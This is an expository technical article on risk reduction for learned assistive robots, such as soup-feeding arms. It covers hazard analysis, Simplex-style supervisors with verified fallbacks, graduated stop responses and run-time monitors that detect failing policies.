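# Risk reduction in learned assistive robots: monitoring, checks before action, safe stopping and human override

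## Learned assistive robots and the risks they bring

An assistive robot helps a person with daily activities, often while touching them. Some robots feed people who cannot lift a spoon. Others pull a sleeve over an arm, lift a person from bed to wheelchair, fetch a dropped phone or guide someone with poor sight along a corridor. Wearable robots, such as powered leg braces, strap onto the body and move with it. The user is the person who receives the help, not the caregiver, who may be in the next room, or the remote operator, who may be in another city.

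For decades, engineers programmed assistive robots by hand. A table-top feeding device, for example, moves its spoon along a stored path when the user presses a switch, and a wheelchair-mounted arm follows a joystick. Increasingly, developers train the controller on data instead. Training lets a robot handle kitchens and bodies that no engineer has described to it, but the robot loses much of the older machines' predictability.

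### From programmed motion to learned policies

A learned policy is a controller, trained from data, that turns sensor readings and instructions into robot actions. Most developers train it on demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and a model trains on the recordings, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The same roboticist was surprised to find one leading company teaching robots to insert keys and spread peanut butter from video alone, with no force sensing. The lack of force sensing is concerning for robots that feed people.

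The most general policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output movements. In a survey of their safety, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts: a visual encoder that condenses the images, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the movement. Training on demonstrations minimises the average of

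$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

where $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at moment $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the sensors have shown so far, $l$ is the instruction, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action. The policy improves, by this measure, whenever it makes the demonstrator's action more likely. No term in the formula stands for harm. A wrong movement over an empty table can cost exactly as much as a wrong movement inside someone's mouth.

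An engineer can specify a programmed feeder's path, speed and pause at the lips, and test the machine against that specification. Nobody can write a complete specification for "help with dinner". In the example from Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies*, a robot handling dinner would have to know whether there is a rice cooker on a high shelf, who has come home hungry from a workout and which guest avoids gluten. A learned policy infers what to do in such cases from patterns in its training data, and a tester has no complete list of right answers to check it against.

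Small changes in what a robot's cameras see can also change what the robot does. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that image noise and a blocked lens lowered the scores of all four general-purpose AI models compared in RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tests. Steam from a bowl of soup could plausibly obscure a real camera in a similar way.

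The evidence on wording is more mixed. In the same tests, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until the testers told it to use the handles, and then it lifted the pot cleanly. This is weak evidence that phrasing alone matters, because the hint added information. The technology site 虎嗅网, in *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), reported little difference between vague and standard instructions for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but said the model may overlook changes in the scene.

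Unfamiliar situations are a deeper problem. A policy that strays slightly from the demonstrated movements receives images that were not in its training data, picks a slightly worse movement and strays further. Li and colleagues list this compounding of errors among the main safety challenges of VLAs. In RoboColiseum, the model failed in a related way when testers removed its record of its earlier actions. It completed only two of four block-placing layouts, while the full system completed all four. In both failures, the robot had already picked up the block and kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Such repetition does little damage to a wooden block, but it could hurt a person if the robot were pushing a spoon against closed lips.

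Developers accept these drawbacks because programmed control handles variety poorly. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test in which a two-armed robot had to pick out the right object. A classical control program succeeded in 30% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra, steering from camera images, succeeded in 90%. This was one small test by a company that sells AI data and evaluation services, but one would expect the learned model to do better.

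### What learned robots could do in late 2026

Success rates are rising quickly but are still low for much household work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid across ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts per task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

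Results on real hardware are similar. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the top language model fully completes one in ten, taking about 30 minutes per completed task, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, which ranks robot policies. Playground calculates that the completion rate would reach about nine in ten within a year if the pace of improvement since September 2026 held. On a separate set of 16 tasks with two-armed robots, OpenAI's newest model had a 41.2% success rate, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

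The highest success rate comes from a narrower job, sorting metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Humanoid robots did this with 96% success in a proof of concept (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026), but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The robots ran a VLA that Google DeepMind released in November 2026 and that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called the company's most capable. In other tasks, the same model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% (凤凰网, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026).

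Even a robot with a low error rate makes many errors if it moves all day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Similarly, if a robot fed someone a bowl of thirty spoonfuls, each spoonful went right 99% of the time, and misses were independent, about one bowl in four would include a miss.

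All of these results come from simulations, laboratories and pilot projects, and none of the tasks described involves touching a person. They provide little evidence of how often a learned policy could feed or dress someone successfully. Rachman and colleagues report that most robots in use are still single-purpose industrial machines, about five million of them, and quote a Google DeepMind robotics director's estimate that robots in daily life are five to ten years away. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* also described the machines as far from ready for the home.

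### Hazard, risk and the order of measures

The running example is a meal eaten with the help of a robot arm mounted beside a dining table. The user, who has little arm movement, asks for some soup. A caregiver has just set it down, still steaming, and left the room.

ISO 12100, the international standard on the general principles of safe machine design, provides the basic terms. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as a chain from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. A hazard is a possible source of injury, here the hot soup. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to the hazard, such as when the spoon is over the user's lap. Harm is the injury itself, here a scald. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so soup that is only warm carries little risk even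 if the robot spills it at every meal.

Physical injury is only part of this. Obi and colleagues distinguish four categories of hazard, which they adapted from ISO 12100 and from ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots:

- Physical hazards include heat, sharp edges and crushing.
- Psychological hazards include fear, intrusion on privacy and loss of dignity. A robot that keeps pressing food on someone who has turned away belongs here.
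- Operational hazards arise when a task exceeds what the robot can safely do, for instance because it cannot see the bowl properly.
- Consequential hazards are dangerous after-effects of an action that looked safe, such as a bowl left at the edge of the table.

ISO 12100 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designers should first make the machine safer, then add protective devices against the risks that remain, and only then rely on information for the user. For the feeding arm, safer design could mean a soft, short spoon and motors too weak to injure. A protective device could stop the arm when contact force passes a limit. Information could be a leaflet with instructions for the caregiver to let soup cool. The order makes sense because removing a hazard protects the user even if a sensor fails or someone forgets a warning.

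However, safer design can remove only a limited part of the risk in assistive work, because some hazards are part of the task. Soup has to be served warm, and an arm strong enough to carry a full pan is strong enough to hurt someone. Much of the risk reduction therefore depends on protective measures, and the standards set levels of reliability for some of these.

### Why assistance is harder than factory work

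Factories have traditionally kept people and robots apart with fences, or slowed the robot as someone approached, and contact usually means that something has gone wrong. But a feeding robot has to put an object into a person's mouth, and a dressing robot has to pull on a limb. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind's robot reasoning model from July 2026 is better than earlier versions at noticing a nearby person and halting, and that it resumes only when the space is empty. This is similar to the factory rule, and a feeding robot could not work under it because the person being fed has to be within reach.

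A factory worker can also usually step back, while the user of a feeding arm may be unable to turn away, push the spoon aside or reach a stop button. The robot may also have little information about the user. Obi and colleagues' system keeps an explicit list of relevant facts it lacks about the person and asks about them instead of assuming the safe answer. For soup, the list might include whether the person has an allergy or difficulty swallowing.

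There may also be no trained operator. At home, the only other person present may be a relative who has never read the manual. Professional care staff have the training but little time. At care facilities in Japan that tried robots, staff had to tend both the robots and the patients, and they typically stopped using the robots within days. This account comes from an article by Samuel Greengard, quoted in the forum thread *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*. It is second-hand, but it suggests that safety plans should not depend on constant human attention.

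### Failure, harm and harmful instructions

A robot can harm someone even when it completes its task, for example by bringing a spoonful of scalding soup to the user's lips. It can also fail without hurting anyone, as when the arm scoops beside the bowl, brings up an empty spoon, and the user has to wait another minute for food.

A robot can cause harm by correctly following an unsafe instruction. Obi and colleagues give the example "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", which is dangerous if the daughter is two years old. They argue that most planners based on language models produce a plan for any command, safe or unsafe.

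A high success rate therefore does not show that a robot is safe. In Artificial Analysis' plant-watering task, an episode counts as a full success if every pot gets enough water and the robot spills no more than 20%. That limit is reasonable for houseplants, but a robot serving hot soup could meet it and still injure someone by spilling a fifth of the bowl in their lap.

### Cognitive and control measures

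Protective measures for learned robots fall into two broad groups. Cognitive measures assess what an instruction implies, what will happen next and what state the person is in. Control measures limit, replace or halt the robot's motion. Google made a similar distinction in *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*, its announcement of the first Gemini Robotics models. It listed collision avoidance, stability and limits on contact force as established physical safeguards, and treated a model's judgement of whether an action is safe in context as a further layer.

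Cognitive and control measures can each be handwritten or learned. A handwritten rule against serving nuts to a user with an allergy is cognitive, because it concerns the meaning of the task. A force limit is a control measure even if a learned model sets its value. Many protective functions need both kinds of measure. For example, recognising that a user is choking is a cognitive step, and withdrawing the spoon is a control step.

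Neither group can replace the other. A force limit will not stop a robot from feeding someone scalding soup if the spoon moves gently, and judging the temperature correctly will not slow an arm that is moving too fast. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid robots and found that most concentrated on physical safety.

### What can go wrong with a bowl of soup

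The table sets out five ways in which the meal could go wrong and the measure that should catch each.

| What goes wrong | What should catch it | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is too hot | A plan check, which examines the instruction and plan before the robot starts. If the temperature is unknown, deferral: the robot asks a person | Cognitive |
| The robot serves the wrong person at the table | The plan check, with deferral if the request leaves the recipient unclear | Cognitive |
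| The arm pushes the spoon too far | A safety filter, which changes or blocks unsafe movements, backed by a protective stop that triggers automatically at a force limit. A failure monitor may notice earlier that the policy is going wrong | Mainly control |
| The user's head moves suddenly | The safety filter, if it tracks the head fast enough; otherwise the protective stop | Control |
| The user has a coughing fit | Recognition of the user's state, then a retreat to the minimum-risk condition, the state with the lowest attainable risk. Human override, if someone can reach it in time | Both |

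The rows differ greatly in how much time the robot has to decide. It can spend several seconds working out whether the soup is too hot, because nothing has moved yet, but it has only a fraction of a second to respond to a head movement. Li and colleagues warn that a safety measure which adds delay can make a correct decision useless, and *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, lists long pauses between commands as a current limitation of language models that control robots. A large model may therefore be suitable for checking the soup but too slow to respond to the head movement. Systems that need both kinds of decision usually leave the fast ones to a supervisor, a separate and simpler component that can restrict the learned policy or take over from it.

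The coughing fit is the hardest of the five because freezing the arm, the natural response in a factory, could leave the spoon between the user's teeth.

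## A supervisor over the learned controller

A learned feeding policy may bring a spoon to someone's mouth correctly thousands of times and still occasionally move in a way nobody expected. One way to use it anyway is to run it under a supervisor, which checks each action and can hand control to a simpler, fixed fallback controller. On a feeding arm, the fallback might brake the arm and then move it slowly back to a resting place over the table. The fallback cannot feed anyone, but engineers can analyse it far more thoroughly than the policy.

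### One control cycle

A robot controller works in short cycles, often many per second. On the feeding arm, one supervised cycle could run like this:

1. The sensors report the current state, including the spoon's position and speed and the position of the user's head.
2. The policy proposes an action, such as moving the spoon 5 mm closer to the mouth.
3. The supervisor calculates where that action would lead and checks whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe from there.
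4. If the check succeeds, a switch passes the action to the motors. If not, the switch discards the action and the fallback takes over.

It would not be enough to check that the next state is harmless, because a harmless state can still leave no way out. Suppose the spoon must not pass a line just behind the front teeth. The fallback needs a time $t$ of 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at a rate $a$ of 0.5 m/s². A spoon moving at speed $v$ will travel a further

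$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. That is 2 cm at a speed of 10 cm/s, but 6 cm at 20 cm/s. If the faster spoon is 3 cm short of the line, it has not hurt anyone yet, but the fallback can no longer keep it from crossing.

The switch should therefore let the policy act only if the fallback could still keep the system safe from the next state. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, $x$ the current state, $u$ the policy's proposed action and $f(x,u)$ the state that follows. The switch passes $u$ if $f(x,u)$ lies in $R$ and otherwise hands control to the fallback. A robot that starts in $R$ then never leaves it, because either the check has confirmed that the next state is in $R$ or the fallback acts from a state already in $R$. This holds for any policy, even one that acts at random.

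In practice, heads move and sensors are imprecise, so the same action could lead to many states, and all of them must lie in $R$. The more head movement the designers allow for, the more often the supervisor will interrupt a meal that would have gone well.

### From Simplex to run-time assurance

This design comes from the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed to change control software safely while a system was running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*). Lui Sha, one of its developers, presented it as a general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarised the principle as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

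Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this kind of supervision with a list-sorting example. A fast sorting program is too complex to verify, while a slow one is simple enough. The system runs the fast program, lets it reorder items but not add or delete any, and checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the list always comes out sorted even if the fast program has many bugs.

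Checking whether a robot's movement is "correct" is harder, because "correct" may have no definition. Sha's solution is to check only whether the system would stay within the limits that the simple controller can handle. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary one can stabilise.

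Aviation engineers now call this approach run-time assurance. The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers it as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. The standard covers aircraft, but two of its ideas also apply well to care robots. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain both in *ASTM F3269*, their account of the draft standard.

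If a function is critical to safety, the supervisor components that keep it within bounds need the same level of assurance that the function itself would have needed without a supervisor. A hastily written script that monitors a feeding policy is therefore not enough to make the arm safe.

The other is coverage, which means that every situation in which the complex function is meant to operate must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the developers must build it or rule out operating in that situation. This rule is demanding for a feeding robot. The robot would not be allowed to put a spoon in the user's mouth unless someone had designed a safe response to a coughing fit while the spoon is there.

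Nagarajan and colleagues also discuss handing control back to the complex function. If the thresholds for taking over and handing back are the same, the system may switch rapidly between controllers, which could make a spoon jitter at the user's lips. A common remedy is to hand control back only once the robot is well inside its normal range.

### The argument for an independent supervisor

The case for this architecture depends on five premises:

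1. Nobody can verify the learned policy well enough by itself.
2. Engineers can verify a simpler supervisor and fallback.
3. The supervisor recognises danger in time.
4. The fallback is safe from every state in which it takes over.
5. The policy and the supervisor do not fail together.

If all five hold, the robot stays within safe limits whatever the policy does.

The least controversial premise is that the policy is hard to verify. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026), who leads a robot safety group at Amazon, points out that classical safety standards assume engineers have fully specified a machine's behaviour, can list its faults and need to validate it only once. He argues that none of this holds for learned robots at scale. Testing alone is a poor substitute for verification, because showing with 95% confidence that a policy makes a dangerous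 error less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without such an error, or more than 340 years for one robot running continuously. Retraining the policy could make much of that evidence obsolete.

### What engineers can verify

There is good evidence that engineers can verify a small supervisor. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear site and is steered by ordinary navigation software. The safety function is a cognitive agent, a program that acts on explicit beliefs and rules, so an engineer can trace the reason for each decision. Its only rule is that the robot must stop if an obstacle is within 5 cm. A separate switch forwards the navigation software's speed commands to the wheels unless the agent requests a stop, in which case it sends zero instead.

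Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to prove that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that it has stopped. They also modelled the switch in a language built for verification and proved that a stop request always overrides the navigation software. They tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, moving some of them while it drove. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold. In simulation, the agent still had to intervene repeatedly after they adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot away from obstacles.

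"Eventually" in the proof sets no deadline, because the model checker could not express one. When the agent carries out its rule, it also adds the belief that it has stopped, so the proof does not show that the wheels have stopped turning. The 5 cm threshold does not vary with speed. With the braking and delay assumed for the spoon above, 5 cm would be enough to stop in only up to about 18 cm/s.

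Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, went further by using Lean, a language in which the same code can be run and proved correct, to write a monitor for robots that share a workspace with people. The proofs show that the robot can continue normally only when the monitor rates the risk as safe. They hold for every choice of safety thresholds, including a stopping distance of zero, so someone still has to choose sensible numbers. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors. The premise therefore holds for the supervisor's logic, which is only one part of a working supervisor.

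### Recognising danger in time

A rule-based supervisor responds only to dangers that someone has written a rule for. Engineers at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, developed SMOF, a method for deriving such rules systematically. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) starts with a hazard analysis and turns each hazard into a condition that must always hold, such as that a mobile robot's arm must be folded whenever its base is moving faster than a set speed.

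The method divides the robot's states into safe, warning and catastrophic ones. In the warning states, the monitor still has time to act. It might brake the base or lock the arm, but locking works only if the arm is already folded, so the monitor needs to brake if the arm is extended and the base is speeding up.

Software then searches for combinations of rules that are both safe and permissive. Safe rules make the catastrophic states unreachable, while permissive rules let the robot reach the other states and do its work. Rules must be permissive as well as safe because a feeding arm that never moved would meet the safety requirement. In an industrial case study, the hazard analysis produced 100 entries with some potential for harm, which the team condensed into 13 conditions. LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists uses of SMOF on a manufacturing robot, an airport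 maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock.

Related work applied this kind of analysis to a robotic rollator, a wheeled walking frame for people who are unsteady on their feet. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* sets out when a safety margin exists and proposes an alternative when it does not. The distinction matters in care because some changes happen without an intermediate stage. A spoon approaches the teeth gradually, so there is time to slow it, but a user may let go of a walking frame without warning.

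Even a good rule fails if the sensors miss the danger. In one scenario from Negri's analysis of warehouse robots, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds while a person steps into the blind spot. In another, no component is broken, but the perception system fails to recognise people in yellow vests because its training data did not prepare it for them. It is therefore much less safe to assume that a robot will recognise a danger in time than to rely on verified logic.

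### A safe fallback and separate failures

Whether the fallback is safe depends heavily on the task. Benjumea and colleagues note that their robot could stop in a hazardous place, and a feeding arm could stop with the spoon in the user's mouth. A fixed retreat is far easier to check than a learned policy, but engineers have to check it from every position where it might start.

The remaining premise, that the policy and the supervisor do not fail together, is easy to rely on too much. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 meals and the supervisor misses one in 100 of those movements. If the two fail independently, the supervisor misses a dangerous movement in one meal in 100,000. But suppose steam on a camera lens causes a tenth of the dangerous movements, and the supervisor misses all of those because it uses the same camera. The rate then rises to about one meal in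 9,000.

Safe-ROS has this weakness because its agent and navigation software share a laser scanner and a computer, although they use different programming languages. Benjumea and colleagues chose this setup for a proof of concept and say that a final version should separate the agent from the navigation software. Sha also says that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component must always run on time. A large model that takes up the whole processor could delay the simple component, even if it never sends a dangerous command.

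### Hazards that depend on meaning

The main objection to the architecture is that simple rules cannot recognise many of the hazards in assistive work. A distance sensor detects a bread roll or a hand in the same place only as an obstacle. The arm can safely pass close to the roll, but it should probably wait for the hand to move. A cup of hot tea also needs more clearance than an empty one. Telling these cases apart usually requires learned perception, and a supervisor that relies on it is as hard to verify as the policy it monitors.

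Evidence on learned supervisors supports the objection. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 1,200 video scenarios from a robot's viewpoint. The models missed certain kinds of hazard, and misleading visual cues could also cause them to make mistakes.

One reply is to use two layers. A simple, verified layer sets limits on distance, speed and force, and a learned layer may only add restrictions. If $A_s$ is the set of actions that the simple layer allows and $A_l$ the set that the learned layer allows, the policy may use only actions in both:

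$$A = A_s \cap A_l$$

If the learned layer mistakes a roll for a hand, the meal takes longer. The simple limits still apply if it makes the opposite mistake, so the user is no worse off than without the layer.

This reply is good but does not solve the original problem, because the guarantee covers only what the simple layer can detect. Protection against the hot tea is still only as reliable as the learned layer. Extra restrictions can also be dangerous. If the learned layer forbids all movement because it has detected a hand near the mouth, the arm may be unable to withdraw the spoon from someone who is choking. The learned layer should therefore not be able to veto the fallback.

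A small table-top arm tested in 2026 combines the two layers. A geometric layer checks every command against limits on joint movement, speed, reach and distance from obstacles. Meanwhile, a small vision-language model on a nearby computer counts the human hands in the camera image, which takes less than half a second. If it counts at least one, the arm makes a protective stop. If it counts none, the arm treats the obstacle as an object and tries to go around it.

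The researchers tried the model on 20 pictures, ten of which showed a hand. It flagged those ten and no others, but the researchers had used the same pictures to choose the wording of the question, so the result is probably optimistic. In one continuous run, they alternated a box and a hand in the arm's path. The arm went around the box, stayed still in all six periods when the hand was present, and resumed once the hand was gone.

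A judgement about an image also becomes outdated as the scene changes. The arm therefore widens its distance from a supposed object as the model's last answer ages. The researchers compared this with two simpler rules on the physical arm:

- When the arm always kept the distance required for a person, it never finished its delivery while the box stayed in place.
- When it trusted the latest answer completely, it finished all six runs, but in one of them the tool ended up inside the box's detected outline after the camera had briefly lost track of the box.
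- When it took the age of the answer into account, it stayed clear of the box in all three runs and finished two.

These samples are too small to show which rule is safer, and the rules also differed in a fixed extra margin.

The design does not fully follow the principle that a learned layer may only add restrictions. An answer of "no hands" shrinks the distance the arm keeps, so a wrong answer can let the arm come closer to a person than it would if every obstacle were treated as a person. The software also counted an unreadable answer as "no hands". For a feeding robot, treating it as a possible hand would be safer.

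### Slowing down before stopping

The simplest supervisor has two states, run and stop. This is easy to verify, but the supervisor can only respond to uncertainty, however slight, by stopping the robot. If a feeding arm stops whenever the camera image is slightly unclear, the user may not get much of the meal, and a caregiver may eventually switch the supervisor off.

A graduated supervisor can slow a robot instead of stopping it. Negri proposes replacing a warehouse robot's run-or-stop logic with a supervisor that limits the robot's speed to 1 m/s within two metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within one metre. The supervisor would also slow the robot to 0.5 m/s when sensor data is unfamiliar or a sensor is degraded. The proposal is still in development and has no field results yet, but a pilot on ten robots is planned.

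Rashid's monitor has four responses:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Nobody is near, and speed and force are normal | Continue |
| A person is within the warning distance, or the robot is too fast | Slow down |
| A person is within the stopping distance, or the contact force is too high | Protective stop |
| The emergency signal is on | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that the monitor always selects the mildest response its safety policy permits for the assessed risk. The monitor responded as intended in seven example situations from an assembly task.

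These rules would not work for feeding without changes. A spoon at someone's lips is well within any reasonable stopping distance, and in Rashid's monitor, normal speed and force cannot lower a risk rating based on distance, so the arm would stop before the user could eat. A feeding robot would need rules that permit contact at the mouth, but only at low speed and with little force. Rashid acknowledges that applications with different risks would need an extended model and new proofs.

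Responses can differ in more than speed. Rizwan, in *Enhancing robot autonomy*, distinguishes four types, which are easy to picture at the dining table:

- An adaptive response changes the movement, for example by slowing the spoon near the face.
- A self-recovering response takes a different route to the same goal, such as backing away and approaching again from the side.
- A temporary response pauses the robot until the hazard is gone, for instance while the user turns to speak to someone.
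- A terminal response ends the task, perhaps by parking the arm because a sensor has failed.

Rizwan tested a medicine-delivery robot at four points with hazards. A fast safety monitor made the robot slow down, stop, go back or retract, and when necessary a slower planner looked for another way to finish the task. The robot completed its task in three of the four cases. In the other, the planner found no alternative route, so the medicine did not arrive.

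Slowing down also makes it easier for the fallback to stop the robot in time. In the earlier example, halving the spoon's speed from 20 to 10 cm/s cut its stopping distance from 6 cm to 2 cm, so the fallback could stop it from positions where it would previously have been too late. However, a slower spoon may spend longer in the user's mouth, so slowing down is a poor choice if the user has just started to cough.

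## Detecting that the learned policy is failing

A failure monitor is software that estimates during a task whether the learned policy is failing or about to fail. It can catch failures that a supervisor checking only distance, speed and force would miss, such as a feeding arm that repeatedly scoops beside the bowl without crossing any of those limits. Most monitors calculate a score each time the policy proposes a movement and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm might pause the arm, call a caregiver or hand control to the fallback.

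### Four warning signs

A monitor may look for any of four things. An input is unfamiliar when it differs from the data the policy learned from. A policy is uncertain when repeated predictions for the same situation differ widely. A task is not progressing when the robot gets no closer to finishing it. A person is in danger when the robot's next movements could injure them. At the dining table, each of these can occur without the other three:

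| What happens | Unfamiliar input | Uncertain policy | No progress | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup comes in a new striped bowl, and the arm copes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The policy has no settled choice of where to put down the empty spoon | No | Yes | No | No |
| The arm keeps scooping beside the bowl | No | No | Yes | No |
| The arm smoothly serves scalding soup | No | No | No | Yes |

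A monitor that measures the policy's uncertainty can miss the danger of scalding soup. If the cameras cannot show temperature, hot soup looks like any other soup, and the policy outputs its usual movement with high confidence. The same monitor might interrupt the meal because the policy is uncertain where to put the spoon, even though the choice is harmless.

Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to failure once a robot takes on new tasks. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors on simulated tasks by the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a monitor of unfamiliar images, this chance was 0.87 when it had trained on all the tasks but only 0.66 on tasks it had not trained on. For a monitor of uncertain actions, it went from 0.79 to 0.84. A robot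 in a home will often meet new objects that it can handle well, and a monitor that treats each one as a failure will soon become a nuisance.

Most research monitors are trained or tuned on runs labelled by whether the robot completed its task. Danger needs separate attention because a robot can complete its task and still scald the user. Other monitors target a danger directly. For example, one from Carnegie Mellon and Siemens warns an operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely, according to the CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*.

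### Disagreement between successive predictions

Many learned policies predict a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then predict again. Successive predictions therefore overlap in time. If one prediction has the spoon moving to the mouth and the next has it returning to the bowl, the policy may be failing.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses this idea in STAC, one of the two parts of a monitor called Sentinel. STAC works as follows:

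1. The policy predicts the next $h$ movements, and the robot carries out $k$ of them.
2. The policy predicts another $h$ movements. The old and new predictions now cover the same $h-k$ moments.
3. STAC draws many samples of each prediction and measures the distance $D$ between the two sets of samples.
4. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

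If $\bar\pi_i$ is the overlapping part of the old prediction and $\tilde\pi_{i+1}$ that of the new one, the score after $j$ updates is

$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(\bar\pi_i, \tilde\pi_{i+1})$$

STAC needs many samples because a good policy may have several acceptable options. If the arm can go around a glass on either side, one sample may go left and the next right by chance. Comparing whole sets of samples shows whether the mix of options has changed. This sampling adds delay. In one comparison on the same hardware, the policy took 67 milliseconds to produce a movement without STAC and 224 milliseconds with it.

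STAC also misses policies that are consistently wrong. In simulated tests where the robot mostly stalled or drifted, STAC caught only 44% of failures. If an arm consistently offered soup to the wrong person, STAC would have no disagreement to measure.

### Combining unfamiliarity with uncertainty

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that combines two of the warning signs, unfamiliarity and uncertainty. To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses a small neural network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to reproduce its outputs on images from successful runs. The two networks' outputs match on familiar images and tend to differ on new ones. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible movements and checks how scattered they are. Two tight clusters, such as movements to the left and right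 of the glass, count as much less uncertain than a wide scatter of unrelated movements.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are high over a short period. Römer and colleagues also tried an alarm that needed only one high score. With a constant threshold, the results over five tasks were:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores must be high | 59% | 13% |
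| Either score is enough | 93% | 57% |

A threshold that varies over the run raised detection under the stricter rule to 91%, but it interrupted 35% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest the "either" rule for cases where a failure could directly endanger people. That makes sense if interruptions are harmless, but a feeding robot that stopped during more than half of the meals it was serving successfully would be frustrating to use. The tests deliberately changed the objects and their positions, so the rate of unnecessary stops might be lower in a familiar kitchen.

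### Signals from inside the policy

A policy's intermediate calculations can also indicate that it is failing. Before choosing a movement, a VLA computes long lists of numbers called internal features. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) found that these features tended to fall in the same region when the VLA was failing, and that this "failure zone" was similar across tasks. In one simulated run, the features entered the zone when the robot dropped a pot.

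SAFE trains a small network to turn these features into a failure score. The policy already computes the features, so SAFE adds less than a millisecond. On simulated tasks not used in training, the better of its two versions gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. This is useful, but far from what one would want as a person's only protection.

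Training SAFE requires examples of failure, and developers can hardly collect hundreds of failed attempts to feed people. SAFE also labels every moment of a failed run as failing, even if the robot worked normally until the last second. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this labelling problem by training the monitor to find the most suspicious moment in each failed run and to keep scores low before it. The monitor's alarms came close to the moments that people had marked as the start of the failure.

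Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid failure data altogether. They label each moment of a successful run with the fraction of time remaining, $1 - t/T$, where $T$ is the length of the run, and fit a simple linear formula that estimates this fraction from the policy's internal features. During a new run, the monitor compares the estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with what it would expect from the average successful length $\mu_T$:

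$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

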